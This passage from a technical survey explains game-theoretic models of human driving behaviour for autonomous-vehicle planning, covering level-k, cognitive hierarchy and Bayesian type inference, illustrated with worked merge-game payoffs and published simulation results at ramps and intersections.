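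If the other driver is pushing ahead because they expect the AV to yield, the AV may be able to change their mind by showing that it won't. But doing so is dangerous if the driver is pushing ahead because they don't mind a near miss.

A person's level is also probably not a stable trait like temperament. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, had the same people play four matrix games and six guessing games, and estimated each person's level in every game. Levels were moderately stable across the matrix games and not stable at all across the guessing games. Quizzes meant to measure strategic intelligence generally failed to predict a person's level. Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt people to use it.

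These experiments did not involve driving, and for a single merge a driver's level needs to stay the same for only a few seconds. But Tian and colleagues simulate a network of 15 junctions in which every car keeps its level throughout, which treats the level as a trait.

### Expecting a mixture of drivers

A level-k driver is sure that everyone else is exactly one level lower. In the **cognitive hierarchy** model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions. If $f(h)$ is the share of level-$h$ players in the population, a level-$k$ player believes that the share is

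$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}, \qquad h < k.$$

The shares of players at each level $h$ follow a Poisson distribution, $f(h) = e^{-\tau}\tau^h/h!$, where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. According to *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an early version of this work, the Poisson form follows from the idea that working memory makes each further step harder. Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits many laboratory games. With that average, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3.

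Now take the merge game with the level-0 rule of Tian and colleagues. Level 0 presses on and level 1 gives way, as before. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 driver believes that the other is level 0 with probability 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 and level 1 with probability 0.6. M's payoffs at level 2 are then

$$\text{Go: } 0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times 4 = -1.6, \qquad \text{Wait: } 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4,$$

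so M waits. In the ordinary level-k model, M would have gone. M needs to believe that H will yield with a probability above 0.8, and at level 2 that probability is $\tau/(1+\tau)$, so M goes only if $\tau$ is above 4. That would mean a population that reasons more than four steps on average, far more than people did in the experiments.

Reasoning at higher levels does not make drivers aggressive again. At $\tau = 1.5$, a level-3 driver expects the other to yield with probability 0.72, and this probability never exceeds 0.78 at any level, because 22% of the population is level 0. Only level-0 drivers, who don't think about the other driver, press on. Both cars press on in about 5% of encounters and both give way in about 60%.

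These figures are close to the mixed equilibrium's 4% and 64% only because of the payoffs used. With a crash payoff of −100, the share of drivers who push falls to about 3% in the mixed equilibrium but stays at 22% in the cognitive hierarchy, because level-0 drivers do not respond to the crash payoff.

The result is just as sensitive to the level-0 rule as before. Camerer and colleagues assume that level-0 players choose at random. If level-0 drivers did the same, a level-2 driver with $\tau = 1.5$ would expect the other driver to yield with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. Going and waiting would each be worth exactly 1.2, and any higher $\tau$ would make the level-2 driver go.

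A driver who expects several kinds of driver seems more realistic than one who is certain of a single kind, but the experimental evidence doesn't clearly favour this assumption. When Crawford and colleagues wrote their survey, no study had cleanly separated the choices that the two models predict, though records of which payoffs players looked up before deciding favoured level-k. Crawford and colleagues also point out that the Poisson form forces some players to be level 0, although most estimates put the real share near zero. The share may be larger on the road, because a driver who is looking at a phone or hasn't noticed the ramp ignores the other car.

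### Drivers who make mistakes

The drivers so far always pick the action they think best. Under **quantal response**, better actions are more likely but errors occur. The usual formula is the logit,

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a_i)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u_i(a')}},$$

where $u_i(a_i)$ is the payoff that driver $i$ expects from action $a_i$ and $\lambda$ is the **precision**. At $\lambda = 0$ the driver chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. **Quantal level-k** models use this formula at every level above 0.

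Suppose M is level 2, expects H to yield and has a precision of 0.5. Going is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1, so M goes with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.5 \times 4}}{e^{0.5 \times 4} + e^{0.5 \times 1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82.$$

Two such drivers would both press on in about two-thirds of encounters instead of all of them. Errors that would lower a driver's payoff more are much rarer. A level-1 driver with the same precision, who expects the other to press on, compares a payoff of −10 for going with 2 for yielding, and goes by mistake only about once in 400 encounters. If M allows for these mistakes, M's probability of going falls only from 82% to 81%.

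The formula gives every action a nonzero probability, which makes it easy to fit a model to recorded driving. But the precision $\lambda$ can only be interpreted relative to the payoffs. If every payoff doubles, $\lambda$ must halve to give the same probabilities, so a value estimated with one reward function does not carry over to another.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, object that the parameter $\lambda$ combines too many explanations for a driver's behavior. A low $\lambda$ might mean that a driver is careless, is indifferent between actions, is torn between several aims, or isn't reasoning as the model assumes. An AV should treat a careless driver differently from an indifferent one, but $\lambda$ doesn't distinguish them.

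### Drivers whose level changes

A modelled driver with a fixed level can't adapt, but some people in Georganas and colleagues' experiment changed their choices when they faced a stronger opponent. To address this, the AV can estimate the other driver's level as they move, as the controllers in both of Tian and colleagues' papers do, or the model can let the driver's level change.

Köprülü and Yıldız model a driver who chooses which level to use. They first train a driving policy for each of levels 1 to 3 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The level-1 policy is trained in traffic of level-0 cars, the level-2 policy in level-1 traffic, and the level-3 policy in level-2 traffic. They then train another program in traffic that mixes levels 0 to 3. Every half second, this program receives the gap and relative speed of three nearby cars, the distance to the end of the merging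 area, and the driver's own speed and lane. It uses these to select one of the three policies, which then selects a driving action, such as accelerating or merging. Both selections use the logit rule, so they are partly random.

The program doesn't track what the other cars have done or estimate their levels, which makes it practical in a crowd, where maintaining a belief about every car would take a lot of computation. In Nagel's experiment a level described how many steps of reasoning a player takes, whereas here it is one of three ready-made driving policies, and the driver picks whichever has earned the most reward in similar situations. In the merge game, levels 1 and 3 both wait and level 2 goes, so choosing a level is the same as choosing an action. The method improves on choosing an action directly only where traffic is complicated enough for the three policies to differ.

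Köprülü and Yıldız argue that their driver is still boundedly rational because each policy it can choose is boundedly rational. But the driver learns to choose between policies through thousands of practice runs against a known mixture of drivers, which is more preparation than a person gets.

Sarkar and colleagues keep the level fixed and vary the behaviour within it. They doubt that drivers would follow only rules as crude as maxmax or avoiding stationary obstacles, so they give the level-0 driver two modes. Each manoeuvre has a safety score from −1 to 1, based on the smallest gap it would leave, and each driver has a threshold for what they find safe enough.

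An accommodating driver waits if any way of waiting meets the safety threshold, and otherwise proceeds. For example, a driver already halfway across the oncoming lane might proceed because stopping there is more dangerous. A non-accommodating driver proceeds if that is safe enough, and otherwise waits. Both count as level 0 because they react to gaps without considering what the other driver wants.

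A level-1 driver doesn't know the other driver's threshold but can narrow it down by watching what they do. Suppose a non-accommodating driver waits when the safest way of proceeding scores 0.2, and proceeds a few seconds later when it scores 0.6. Their threshold must be at least 0.2 and below 0.6. The level-1 driver keeps one such range for the case where the other driver is accommodating and another for the case where they aren't, and responds to the actions that remain possible.

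Level-1 drivers have their own thresholds. They consider only safety until a manoeuvre is safe enough to pass the threshold, and then consider only progress. The threshold represents a driver's temperament separately from the level of reasoning, so a level-1 driver can be bold or timid.

Level-0 drivers can also switch modes. For example, a driver waiting to turn left might start out accommodating and then lose patience. Sarkar and colleagues do not specify what causes the switch, so their model can describe a driver who has lost patience but cannot predict when that will happen.

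## What does the car do when it does not know the other driver's style?

A merging driver should go if the mainline driver will yield and wait otherwise, but doesn't know in advance what kind of driver they are facing. In game theory, a **type** is a hidden trait, such as being cautious or aggressive, that fixes a driver's payoffs or behaviour. Each driver knows their own type and holds a **belief** about the others, which is a probability for each type they might be. A game with types and beliefs is a **Bayesian game**.

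Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, showed how to analyse games whose players are unsure of each other's payoffs, available actions or information. The method adds an imaginary lottery before play starts, which draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that everyone knows (the **prior**). Each player learns only their own type. Players are then unsure only about the result of the lottery, so the ordinary Nash equilibrium applies again.

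A strategy in a Bayesian game lists an action for every type the driver could be, for example "yield if cautious, keep speed if aggressive". H will only ever use one half of that list, but M has to consider both halves. In a **Bayesian Nash equilibrium**, no type of any driver expects to gain by changing only their own action. If $t_i$ is driver $i$'s type, $s_i^*(t_i)$ is the action that this type takes and $p$ is the belief about the other drivers' types, then

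$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim p}\big[u_i(s_i^*(t_i), s_{-i}^*(t_{-i}); t_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}\sim p}\big[u_i(a_i, s_{-i}^*(t_{-i}); t_i)\big]$$

for every driver $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i$.

### The merge game with a hidden type

Suppose H has two possible types. A cautious H dislikes passing close to a merging car, so its payoff for keeping speed when M waits is 0 instead of 4. An aggressive H hates giving way, so its payoff for yielding when M goes is −12 instead of 2, which is worse than the −10 for a near miss. The other payoffs stay the same. The cautious H then yields and the aggressive H keeps speed, whatever M does.

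Let $p$ be M's probability that H is cautious. As in the mixed equilibrium, going is worth $14p - 10$ and waiting is worth $2 - p$, so M should go only if $p$ is above 0.8. With a prior of 0.6, going is worth −1.6 and waiting is worth 1.4, so M waits.

This game has a single equilibrium for any prior other than exactly 0.8, so the problem of choosing between Go/Yield and Wait/Keep disappears, but only because each type of driver acts the same way whatever M does. Suppose the cautious H is replaced by an ordinary H with the original payoffs, and that 90% of drivers are ordinary. In one equilibrium, M goes, ordinary drivers yield and aggressive drivers keep speed. In another, M waits and everyone keeps speed, because an ordinary driver has no reason to yield to a car that waits. Hidden types therefore don't settle who goes first unless some of them would act the same way regardless of what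 M does.

The shared prior is also a strong assumption. According to *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, the players' beliefs must be consistent with everyone having been drawn at random from populations whose mix of types is common knowledge. On a ramp, M and H must agree on what share of drivers are cautious, and each must know that the other agrees. A driver who learnt to drive in a politer town might expect a larger share to be cautious, which would break the assumption.

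### Revising the belief

While M waits, H eases off slightly. Suppose a cautious driver would do this with probability 0.7, and an aggressive driver, who might just be adjusting to the car ahead, with probability 0.2. These two numbers are the **likelihoods** of the observation. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

$$p' = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.84.$$

Going is now worth 1.76 and waiting 1.16, so M goes. If H had held speed instead, the belief would have dropped to 0.36 and M would have kept waiting. The update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so likelihoods of 0.35 and 0.1 would have produced the same belief.

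*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) repeats this calculation as the cars move. The software works out the other car's acceleration from its change in speed and compares how probable that acceleration is for each type.

The calculation treats 0.7 and 0.2 as fixed. An ordinary H who understood M's reasoning would know that easing off invites M to go, which gives H 2, while holding speed makes M wait, which gives H 4. So this H would hold speed to look aggressive. If every driver who might yield reasoned this way, every H would hold speed, and M would learn nothing about H's style from watching.

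### Three methods called Bayesian

Researchers on driving use the word "Bayesian" for methods that differ a great deal.

A **full Bayesian game** gives every car a type and beliefs and solves for all their strategies together, so it can include a human driver who tries to look aggressive. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) solves for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when another car wants to merge into the AV's lane. The AV slows down more when it assigns a higher probability to the other car wanting a high speed and therefore merging in front.

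**Planning against a belief** means predicting the other driver's behaviour with a model that has one version per type, then choosing the AV's plan with the best average result across the types. In the merge game with stubborn types, this gives the same answer as solving the full game, because neither type of H reacts to M.

An **ad hoc update** changes a belief-like number between 0 and 1 by a preset step instead of using likelihoods.

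Some planners mix these methods. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* assumes that the driver behind the chosen gap will either yield or assert priority. Its planner predicts that driver's next position in each case, allows for random error, and applies Bayes' rule with proper likelihoods. It then uses the resulting belief in a cruder way, multiplying the surrounding cars' costs for each action by one minus the belief in that action and looking for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With a belief of 0.9 in yielding, the cost of yielding shrinks to a tenth of its original value. This tilts the game towards what the driver will probably do, but the result is no longer an expected payoff.

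The same planner then generates a path with a shared beginning and several branches, one for each possible outcome of the game. The beginning must be safe for every outcome, while each branch must be safe only for its own. The car can therefore drive less cautiously than if it followed a single path that had to be safe for every outcome. But the planner assumes that the car will know for certain which outcome it faces by the time the branches separate.

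### Two ad hoc rules for estimating a driver's level

Tian and colleagues' controllers estimate whether the other driver is level 1 (cautious, in their model) or level 2 (aggressive). After each step, the controllers check which level's predicted action is closer to what the driver did.

In the 2018 roundabout controller of Tian and colleagues, the belief $P$ in a level changes by

$$P_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)P + \beta \ \text{ if the action matches that level}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)P \ \text{ otherwise},$$

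where $\beta$ is the step size. They set it at 0.6, so one matching action raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Tian and colleagues' later junction model raises the probability of the matching level by the same amount, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. With the same starting belief of 0.5 and step of 0.3, the belief in the matching level becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62.

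Like Bayes' rule, both rules leave the beliefs unchanged when all levels predict the same action, as when the cars are still far apart. But neither rule uses likelihoods, so weak evidence counts as much as strong evidence. Suppose level 1 would brake at 2.5 m/s² and level 2 would accelerate at 2.5 m/s². A driver who barely lifts off the accelerator is slightly closer to level 1, and both rules treat this as a full match. If this movement had a likelihood of 0.5 for level 1 and 0.4 for level 2, Bayes' rule would raise the belief in level 1 only from 0.5 to 0.56.

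The step of 0.6 also means that the roundabout controller always plans against whichever level fitted the driver's last informative action, regardless of earlier actions. It plans against level 2 if its belief in level 2 is at least 0.5 and against level 1 otherwise. Any match with level 2 raises that belief to at least 0.6, and any mismatch cuts it to 0.4 or less. Earlier actions count for more under the junction rule. With the same step, three matches in a row raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.74, and one contrary action then lowers it only to 0.51.

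It can help if the car quickly discards old evidence about the other driver. In one test of the roundabout controller, a person controlling the other car sped up, and the AV classed them as aggressive and slowed. The person then realised they were too close and braked, so the AV changed its estimate and went first. The controller avoided collisions, deadlocks and serious lane violations in 93.4% of 1,000 simulations against modelled drivers, and in 88.6% of 70 trials against seven people using a keyboard. But a driver who brakes briefly and then keeps going would mislead it, at least until their next action that reveals their style.

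Both controllers also plan against only the most likely level and ignore the probability of the others. In the merge game, if M believes with probability 0.6 that H is cautious, this rule makes M go, although the average payoff of going is −1.6. The rule makes M go once the belief passes 0.5, but going is the better choice on average only above 0.8. Replanning every quarter of a second gives the AV a chance to back out, which M does not have in the one-shot merge game.

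### A planner that solves the full game

*Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines driver types by the target speeds a car can choose. In its ramp test, every car starts at 7 m/s. An aggressive car can choose a target of 7, 8, 10 or 12 m/s, and a conservative one 6, 4, 2 or 0 m/s. So an aggressive car never slows down and a conservative one always does, much like the stubborn types in the merge game. For all types, the model scores outcomes on safety, comfort, progress and staying near the planned path.

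A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is hard to compute with several cars, so the planner looks for a looser solution, a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint plans for all the cars, such that no driver, whatever their type, would expect to do better by deciding in advance to ignore it and follow a plan of their own.

In the original merge game, a coin toss between Go/Yield and Wait/Keep is a solution of this kind. If both drivers obey the coin, each gets 3 on average. If only H obeys it, M averages −3 by always going and 1.5 by always waiting.

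The planner finds the distribution by simulating the game thousands of times. In each round it draws a type for every car from the current belief. It then calculates how much better each alternative action would have done and adds this to the action's total from earlier rounds, called its regret. Actions with the largest regret become more likely in later rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that the distribution of actions played across all rounds approaches the equilibrium as the number of rounds increases.

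Drivers on a real road have no shared coin to watch. Huang and colleagues recognise this and have each simulated car take its own most probable plan. In the coin example, Go and Wait are equally probable for M, so this rule can't choose between them. In the simulations, the cars' types probably have a large effect on who goes first, because a conservative car can't speed up and an aggressive one can't slow down.

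In Harsanyi's model a lottery assigns each player a type, but the AV can choose its own. The planner calculates the average payoff of each type the AV could adopt and picks the type with the highest. In the merge game with a belief of 0.6, M's expected payoff is −1.6 if it can only go and 1.4 if it can only wait, so M adopts the cautious type. The planner does not assume human drivers choose their types this way, because their choices also depend on habit and destination and may not be optimal.

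The planner starts by treating all driver types as equally likely. After each move, it compares where a car ended up with where each type's plans would have taken it, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about that car's type. It also updates the belief that others should hold about the AV, assuming everyone has seen the same movements and reached the same conclusions.

In the ramp test, one human-driven car started 2 m ahead of the AV and another 2 m behind, measured along the road. One was in the AV's target lane, and the other was trying to move into it. The experimenters fixed each human driver's type. The driver ahead was always aggressive, and the driver behind was conservative in half the scenarios. The AV slowed at first in every scenario because it didn't know the types. When the driver behind was conservative, the AV then sped up and merged between the two cars. When that driver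 was aggressive, the AV braked further and merged behind both.

The intersection test was a left turn without signals, with one human-driven car coming from the AV's left and another from the opposite direction. Each car's type combined a route with a temperament, and the human drivers' types were again set in advance and stayed fixed. The AV also considered types for itself that went straight, because the other drivers didn't know it meant to turn.

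| Car from the left | Oncoming car | What the AV did |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | Waited for both |
| Aggressive | Conservative | Let the car from the left go, then turned ahead of the oncoming car |
| Conservative | Aggressive | Swerved right and passed behind the oncoming car |
| Conservative, going straight | Conservative | Turned ahead of both |
| Conservative, turning left | Conservative | Waited for both, as there was no room to cut across |

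The AV had no collisions in 8 ramp runs or 40 left-turn runs. Huang and colleagues compared it with a planner that did not model driver types and let every car choose from the full range of speeds. That planner collided in 4 of the 8 ramp runs and 15 of the 40 left-turn runs. In one ramp scenario, it reached an equilibrium in which the AV merged ahead of the car 2 m behind, but that car's driver was aggressive and accelerated into the AV.

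The comparison is evidence that ignoring driver types is dangerous, but not that the full game is needed. A planner that only updated its belief about the other driver's type and played the best response to that belief might have avoided the same collisions. The simulated human drivers also ran the same kind of game solver as the AV, with types from the AV's own list.

The assumption that both drivers reach the same conclusions may matter more with real people. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) simulated two AVs merging. When each car knew the other's type, the less aggressive one gave way safely. In the other simulations, each car started by assuming that the other was non-aggressive and had to learn its actual type. When each also assumed that the other already knew its type, both learnt the wrong values and they collided. A car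 that is still learning moves differently from one that knows, and a car that doesn't allow for this misreads the other's uncertainty as driving style. When each car allowed for the other still learning, the less aggressive one gave way again, though a little late.

### Moving in order to learn

The value of an observation is how much it raises M's expected payoff. With a belief of 0.6 and no further information, M waits and expects 1.4. If M can watch before deciding, it sees H ease off half the time, and then it goes and expects 1.76. The other half of the time, it waits and expects 1.64. The average is 1.70, so watching is worth 0.30.

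Suppose M edges towards the line, and this makes a cautious H ease off with probability 0.9 and an aggressive H with probability only 0.1. M's expected payoff rises to 2.54. Edging over is worth up to 0.84 more than just watching, so M should do it if the added risk and discomfort lower its payoff by less than that. If M knew H's type for certain, its expected payoff would be 3.2, which is 1.8 more than the original 1.4.

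The merging planner with the branching paths can do this by steering to the line between the two lanes, and its cost function rewards movements that help identify the other driver's intention. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a method that chooses the movement expected to most reduce the entropy of the AV's belief. Entropy measures how evenly a belief is spread, and is zero when the AV is certain. In the paper's example, the AV began with a broad belief over aggressive, neutral and cooperative drivers and made a probing move. The probability of an aggressive driver rose at first, then the belief moved towards neutral and then cooperative as the driver responded.

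Lower entropy does not always help the AV decide. If M's belief in a cautious H were 0.2, seeing H ease off would raise it only to 0.47. M would wait at either belief, so the observation would have no value. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) addresses this by letting the AV seek information while the driver's character is unclear, then shift to completing the manoeuvre as further information becomes less useful.

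### When the belief is weak

An encounter may be too short for the AV to learn much about the other driver. The AV can then plan for the worst case, but a car that always does this rarely manages to merge. In *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sankar and Han (2019) make the worst case depend on the AV's belief about the driver. Their AV allows for errors in its forecast of each car's position and picks the plan with the best result under the most harmful error. One part of the allowance covers the simplified physics and stays constant. The other covers uncertainty about the driver, and the AV multiplies it by the probability that the driver is aggressive (level 0 in their model).

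The AV initially assigns every driver a probability of 1 of being aggressive. If a driver's action fits the cautious model better, the program adds a fixed amount to that model's probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is another ad hoc rule, but it can raise a probability from zero, which Bayes' rule can't do because it multiplies the old probability by a likelihood.

Sankar and Han simulated a motorway lane change in which all the human drivers were cautious, though the AV didn't know it.

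| Planner | Runs with a collision | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for errors | 21% | 78% |
| Allowance shrinks with the belief | 2% | 93% |
| Full allowance throughout | 1% | 75% |

With the full allowance, the AV neither collided nor changed lane in about a quarter of runs. Shrinking the allowance removed most of this hesitation and raised the collision rate by one percentage point. But every driver in the test was cautious, so shrinking it was always the right decision. The test doesn't show what happens when an aggressive driver briefly looks cautious.

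In a related approach, Wang and colleagues' 2026 controller, tested at merges and unsignalised intersections, ties its safety margin to how clear its belief about the other driver is. It uses **conditional value at risk**, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. In the merge game, suppose M judges each action by the worst fifth of its outcomes. At a belief of 0.84, going scores −7.2 and waiting scores 1, so M waits even though going is better on average. M would need a belief of about 0.96 to go. A planner can make this standard stricter or looser by changing the share of bad cases it counts.

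### When drivers are in different games

In a Bayesian game, drivers may be unsure of each other's types, but they agree on which types are possible. A **hypergame** drops this requirement, so each driver acts on their own understanding of the game, which can be wrong.

Suppose H yields because it is convinced that M will force its way in, although M has the ordinary payoffs. If M knows what H thinks, M goes and gets 4. If M doesn't know and expects H to insist on priority, M waits, and both cars slow down unnecessarily. The participants in Geary and colleagues' simulator, who had heard different things about the same AV program, were in a similar position. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) uses hypergames to model another kind of misperception, in which traffic hides one car from another driver's view.

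Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, model one human driver among several AVs that communicate with each other. The human can't see the exact weights in an AV's payoffs, but recognises a general style, such as favouring comfort or a steady speed, and assumes that the AV has the typical weights of that style. The human also ignores gains below a certain threshold. The AVs know that the human's picture is simplified, so they work out the game as the human sees it, predict the human's path from that, and plan their own.

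The result is a **hyper Nash equilibrium** if every car's plan is the best one in the game as its driver sees it, and nobody has a reason to change plans after seeing what the others do. For the human, a reason counts only if it is larger than the threshold. Chen and colleagues prove that the cars reach such an equilibrium if the AVs know the human's true weights and the human's threshold is large enough. The further the AVs' true weights are from the typical ones, the larger the threshold has to be.

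The AVs learn the human's weights by finding those that best explain the human's observed path within the game as the human sees it. Chen and colleagues simulated a lane change with one human-driven car and three AVs. In the first test, the AVs learnt the weights from the complete encounter and then replanned it from the start, and every run succeeded. AVs that didn't model the human's mistaken view of the game often failed, even when their estimate of the human's weights was nearly right. The simulated human made exactly the kind of mistake that the AVs expected, and the AVs knew where the human was heading.

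In another test, the AVs had to estimate the human driver's weights during the lane change. For the first 1.2 seconds, the human-driven car held a constant speed because no AV had come close enough to affect it. Any set of weights explained this equally well, so the AVs could not find the right ones. Once the cars began to interact, the error in the estimated weights fell below 4% and stayed there.

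## What do the models predict at ramp merges?

In the merge game so far, M can wait for one mainline car after another and get the same payoff each time. On a real ramp the lane ends, so waiting becomes worse for M with every metre. Lin and Tian list this urgency as a distinguishing feature of on-ramp merging, along with the short space and the unequal positions of the two drivers.

To add the ramp to the game, subtract a cost $c$ from both of M's Wait payoffs and let it grow as the ramp runs out. If $p$ is M's probability that H will yield, going is still worth $14p - 10$, but waiting is now worth $2 - p - c$. M should therefore go if

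$$p > \frac{12 - c}{15}.$$

Suppose waiting costs M 3 points for every 50 m of a 200 m ramp.

| Ramp used | Cost $c$ | M's payoff for waiting (H yields / H keeps speed) | Belief M needs before going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 1 / 2 | 0.80 |
| 50 m | 3 | −2 / −1 | 0.60 |
| 100 m | 6 | −5 / −4 | 0.40 |
| 150 m | 9 | −8 / −7 | 0.20 |
| 200 m | 12 | −11 / −10 | 0 |

At the end of this ramp, stopping is as bad for M as a crash. Few designers would set the payoffs that way. Liu and colleagues, for example, penalize a collision more than leaving the road, so M merges only when it has some confidence that H will make room.

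On a motorway, H can also speed up to close the gap, or move over if the next lane is free. The table of the merge game includes neither option. Suppose moving over is worth 3 to H whatever M does. H then prefers to keep speed only if the probability that M goes is below 1/14, or about 7%, compared with 20% when H's only alternative is to slow down. A free lane therefore makes H much more willing to make room for M.

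The mixed equilibrium also makes a prediction at the ramp that seems backwards. As $c$ rises from 0 to 6, the probability of H yielding that leaves M indifferent falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while M still goes only 20% of the time. H would therefore be less likely to make room for a driver who is running out of road.

### The first merging games

Game models of merging go back at least to *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999). Many earlier studies considered only how mainline traffic affects the merging car. Kita pointed out that mainline drivers often make room by moving into the next lane, so each driver's choice depends on the other's. He modelled the two drivers as players in a game and applied the model to video recordings of a merging section.

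*A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) describes Kita's game, in which M merges or stays in the ramp lane and H gives way or doesn't. The main payoff is the **time to collision**, the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 20 m gap closing at 4 m/s gives 5 seconds. Kita assumed that the drivers have perfect information and hold their speeds throughout the merge. Kang and Rakha consider both assumptions unrealistic, and the second means that drivers can't make room by slowing down.

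An observer can record what drivers do but not their payoffs, and each driver's choice depends on the payoffs of both, so an analyst has to estimate the two sets of payoffs together. Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama proposed a joint estimation model in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction* (2002). Liu07, a 2007 model by another group, estimates the payoffs in two layers. The inner layer takes a trial set of payoffs and finds the Nash equilibrium for each recorded merge. The outer layer adjusts the payoffs until the predicted actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The model assumes that M wants to spend as little time as possible on the ramp and that H wants to change speed as little as possible. But Kang and Rakha point out that drivers often use the ramp to get up to motorway speed, so the goal it assumes for M is doubtful.

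Kang and Rakha's own model gives M three actions: merge now, wait for H to pass, or overtake H and take the gap in front. H can yield or block. The model also has a "forced merging payoff" that makes merging more attractive as the ramp runs out. It treats the end of the lane as a stopped car. If $d$ is the safe distance from a stopped car at M's current speed and $r$ is the length of ramp left, the payoff is

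$$\left[\frac{\max(d - r,\, 0)}{d}\right]^2.$$

If $d$ is 60 m, the payoff is 0 with 60 m left, 0.25 with 30 m left and 0.56 with 15 m left. So the pressure to merge grows slowly at first and then faster, unlike the steady penalty in the merge game above.

The drivers play the game again every half second, and the payoffs accumulate so that a small change in the gap doesn't reverse a driver's decision. Each new round counts 1.4 times as much as the one before, so the latest round always makes up roughly 30% or more of the total. Kang and Rakha fitted the model to recorded merges on the US-101 motorway in Los Angeles, then tested it on 819 observations from a later 15-minute period. It predicted about 86% of them correctly, but so did a version without the accumulation. Drivers rarely competed for a gap in these recordings, so a model that always predicted cooperation might have scored well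 too.

### What happens when games drive all the cars

Predicting single decisions is easier than producing safe traffic. *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) simulates whole streams of cars using Liu07, Kang and Rakha's model, and Yu18, a 2018 model in which the two cars choose their accelerations in turn. It compares these with the Gipps model, a standard rule from 1986 in which M waits for a safe gap without relying on other drivers to make room.

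The simulated motorway had three lanes and an acceleration lane of only 40 m. The heaviest traffic was 100 cars per mile, about 50% above the density at which the road reaches capacity. The table shows averages over 20 one-hour runs.

| Model | Merges per hour | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps (no game) | 1,737 | 0 |
| Kang and Rakha | 2,179 | 268 |
| Liu07 | 2,509 | 823 |
| Yu18 | 2,540 | 786 |

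Many more cars merged onto the motorway with the game models, but Liu07 had about one crash for every three merges. Its drivers play the game once, when M reaches the acceleration lane, and don't reconsider if the other driver does something unexpected. Yu18 repeats the game every 0.3 seconds but has no term for the end of the lane, so cars delayed merging and then merged dangerously at the last moment. Kang and Rakha's model repeats the game and accounts for the end of the lane, which probably explains much of its better record.

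The crash counts partly reflect a rule in Solernou and colleagues' simulation that made a car merge if it reached the end of the lane still intending to, even if merging was dangerous. In a second simulation, based on a real stretch of the I-80 motorway in California with a longer ramp, the four models produced similar numbers of merges. Kang and Rakha's model produced hardly any crashes there, but Liu07 and Yu18 still produced some.

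The simulated cars also merged as soon as the model allowed, whereas most drivers in the I-80 recordings used the whole acceleration lane. A cost that rises along the ramp gives M a reason to merge early, but doesn't explain why real drivers wait.

### An aggressiveness setting

Yoo and Langari's Stackelberg model from 2020 makes M the leader, and M can merge or stay in the ramp lane. M's opponent is the nearest competing car on the mainline. Each option's score is the clear road ahead in that lane, up to a limit, minus a penalty. The penalties are

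$$\text{merging: } D + v_r T - d_r, \qquad \text{staying: } D + vT - d_e.$$

Here $D$ is the distance needed to change lanes, $d_r$ is the distance to the car behind in the target lane, $v_r$ is that car's relative speed, $v$ is M's own speed and $d_e$ is the length of ramp left. The penalty for staying rises by one point for every metre M drives. $T$ is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and it is smaller for an aggressive driver.

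If M decides not to merge immediately, it plays a second game, using predicted positions, to decide whether to speed up and pass its opponent or slow down and compete with the next car back.

Yoo and Langari simulated cautious, normal and aggressive versions of M. The mainline cars drove at 80 km/h and M entered at 70 km/h. In the first scenario, M started 5 m ahead of the nearest mainline car, with another car 15 m behind that one. The normal and aggressive drivers merged ahead of both cars, while the cautious driver slowed down and merged behind both. In the second scenario, M started 5 m behind one car and 10 m ahead of another. The aggressive driver merged between them, and the normal and cautious drivers merged behind both.

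Aggressive drivers end up further forward in the results, as expected, but the formulas don't guarantee this. At 70 km/h, cutting $T$ by one second lowers the penalty for staying by about 19 points. The same cut lowers the penalty for merging by only about 3 points if a car behind is closing at 10 km/h. These terms alone would make an aggressive driver more inclined to stay on the ramp, so other parts of the model must outweigh them. The mainline cars held preset speeds in these runs, so the results show how M picks a gap but not how M and H negotiate.

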